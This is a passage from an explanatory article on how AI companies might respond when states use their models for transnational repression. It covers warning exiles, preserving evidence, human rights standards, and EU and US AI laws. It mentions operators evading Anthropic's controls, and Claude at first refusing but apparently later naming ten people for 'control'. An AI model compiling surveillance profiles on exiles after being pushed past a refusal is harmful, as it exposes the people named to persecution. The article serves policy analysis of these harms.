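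By 8 November, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the article. Anthropic's September report is not a response, because it came out before the article. The companies may have discussed the proposals privately.

### Warning individuals and communities

Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. In March 2025, Google's warnings alerted members of the World Uyghur Congress to an attack with a spyware-infected word processor. Both companies limit what they reveal. Google sends its warnings in batches, rather than as soon as it detects an attack, so that attackers cannot easily work out what gave them away. Apple does not tell users what triggered a warning.

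Google and Apple can warn users through their own accounts, and users can respond by changing a password or updating a phone. An AI company may have only a pseudonym and a birthplace from the operator's file to identify the target. Changing a password does not undo a dossier, but an exile who is warned can alert relatives, take down old posts or avoid going to a march alone.

A specific warning would have been particularly useful to the Uyghur Post. The operator in GTG-14010 planned to file mass complaints against its journalists, portray them as a foreign front and use bots to amplify the attacks. Staff who knew of the plan could have told social media platforms to expect false complaints. Anthropic does not say whether it contacted the outlet before publishing its report.

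Publishing a report is enough to warn some targets. Anthropic's report names the Uyghur Post and Li Ying's "Teacher Li" account, but not the college instructor in the Falun Gong dossiers. Omitting the name protects the instructor's privacy but makes it hard for them to recognise themselves. Publication is also slow. Anthropic published the report on 10 September, about six weeks to eight months after it found and stopped the surveillance operations.

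Pundyk and colleagues recommend warning whole communities, in formats and languages their members can understand, because many targets do not use the AI service. The FBI has published similar warnings since August 2021, in bulletins about the risks that Uyghurs and other diaspora groups face from foreign governments. Anthropic could, for example, have told Uyghur organisations in Turkey that a Chinese security bureau was collecting details of their event venues, without having to identify everyone who might attend.

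A vague notice could do more harm than good. Most Uyghur activists already assume that China monitors them, so they would learn little from a general reminder, and it might lead some to stay at home. A useful notice would describe the specific tactic and what people can do about it.

A company that wants to warn individuals must first identify them and find their contact details, which means repeating some of the operator's research on the exiles. Suppose an operator's files name 500 people and the company finds likely contact details for 200. If 5 percent of those matches are wrong, ten strangers will receive a warning meant for somebody else. If the warning is detailed, each of them will learn that a state is interested in a particular activist.

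Investigators can be wrong about the operator too. If they mistake a scholar's project for a security service's, a warning will frighten people for no reason. Anthropic's confidence in its attributions varies, so a warning could state how sure the company is and describe the activity without naming a government.

Exiles may reasonably distrust a real warning because attackers send fake ones. The phishing group that targeted Mehmet Tohti sent him a fake Google security alert. An unexpected message from an AI company whose products he had never used might have looked even more suspicious. AI companies could make their warnings easier to verify by sending them through an organisation the exile already knows. Information has also passed from an outside group to an AI company, when a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central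 African Republic.

A warning may also tip off the operator, particularly if there are informers in the community. Before a ban, this could lead the operator to abandon accounts that investigators are still tracing. The risk is smaller after a ban, because the operator already knows that the company has noticed something. A warning may also endanger people still living under the government concerned. For example, Chinese police could intercept a message to one of the ten private citizens whom Claude named for "control".

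Police in the host country can sometimes reach people whom a company cannot. In 2017 Turkish officials gave German intelligence the names, addresses and phone numbers of people in Germany, along with secretly taken photographs. German authorities, including state police, warned those people that Turkey was watching them and that they might face reprisals if they travelled to Turkey.

Exiles from a police state may not trust an officer who warns them that they are a target. The host country's security agencies may also want to keep the case secret, which Deibert thinks can hinder efforts to help victims. Freedom House advises police to build trust with exile communities before a threat escalates and to make clear that people who come forward will not suffer for it. It also wants police to consult technology companies on guidance about documenting harassment.

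Anstis and Michaelsen's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* calls on governments to put victims' safety ahead of the strategic importance of the state responsible. For a company, this would mean warning targets even when a friendly government or a major customer runs the operation. The Citizen Lab's *Transnational Repression in the Age of Upheaval* (2026) summarises a policy brief that criticises Canada's "uncritical embrace of AI" and urges the government to engage with vulnerable communities. Those communities could tell officials and companies which channels they trust before an urgent warning is needed.

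### Preserving evidence

Digital repression that escalated into physical harm has already led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*, Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including the data they used to identify who was responsible. A dated prompt could show who asked for an exile's home address and when. Anthropic's public summaries would be much less useful in court because they leave out most of the underlying material.

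In 2019 WhatsApp notified about 1,400 users that Pegasus spyware had targeted them, and used its evidence in a lawsuit against NSO Group, the spyware's maker. American courts rejected NSO's argument that it was immune because it worked for foreign governments. Suing the governments themselves is harder. The Citizen Lab's summary of Anstis and Michaelsen's article lists immunity, territorial limits on courts' powers and geopolitical interests among the obstacles.

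An AI company's records can also endanger exiles, because they may contain everything in the operator's dossiers. A hacker could steal the records, or a repressive government might request them through official channels. Harrison and Wisniak warn that such governments can exploit the intelligence-sharing duties in counter-terrorism and cybercrime agreements to identify targets.

Companies could reduce these risks by restricting access to the records and deleting them after a fixed period. But if the period is too short, companies may delete the evidence before an exile learns of a reason to sue, which is another argument for warning people early. Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that what companies should keep depends on local law and is still disputed.

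### What human rights standards ask of companies

Pundyk and colleagues base their recommendations on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should address human rights harms they are involved in, but the principles are not a treaty and do not themselves create legal duties.

Under the principles, a company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should help remedy it. If the harm is only linked to its product through a business relationship, the company should try to prevent or reduce the harm but does not have to provide a remedy itself.

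Anthropic could argue that its products were only linked to the harm, because the operators broke its rules and evaded its controls. That argument is fairly strong for the Iranian spyware developer, whose separate requests looked like ordinary web programming. It is weaker in the case of the ten people named for "control", because Claude at first refused. If Anthropic contributed to harm in that case, telling the ten people might be part of a remedy, provided Anthropic could do so safely.

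The European Parliament's 2025 resolution on transnational repression does not create legal duties for AI companies either, since it only states the Parliament's position.

### Whether AI laws cover this misuse

The EU AI Act is binding, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI has a similar exemption. Harrison and Wisniak object that "national security" is so poorly defined that governments can use it to avoid safeguards. The Act's territorial limits matter more than this exemption for a police unit in China, because the Act hardly applies to an office that uses AI outside the EU and keeps the results there.

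The Act does apply to companies that offer their models in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident even if nobody dies or is injured. A surveillance operation against exiles in Europe might therefore qualify, depending on which rules it broke and how much the model contributed. If it did, the developer would have to report it to regulators but would have no duty under the Act to tell the exiles.

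Harrison and Wisniak warned in March 2026 that a proposed amendment, the Digital Omnibus, would delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect in July and postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include some used for policing and border control. The delay therefore matters more to exiles whom European border software might wrongly flag than to exiles about whom a foreign state used Claude to write dossiers.

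California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The law is mainly about catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model acting in certain ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

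The documented operations against exiles do not fit this definition. They threatened people one at a time, the harm rarely involved property, and human operators directed the work. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on mass casualties and damage on the scale of $1 billion. Neither law requires a company to warn people whom a user has profiled.

State laws also face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy. It also tied some federal funding to states' compliance. Harrison and Wisniak fear that the order will weaken state safeguards without replacing them with federal ones. Overturning SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remove little direct protection for exiles, but lawmakers would lose reporting systems that they could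 have extended to government surveillance.

The federal rules Anthropic has proposed would probably leave the same gap. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) asks governments to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents. It also calls for investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder. Unless lawmakers defined reportable incidents more broadly, a company could comply without reporting that a state had used its model to compile dossiers on exiles.
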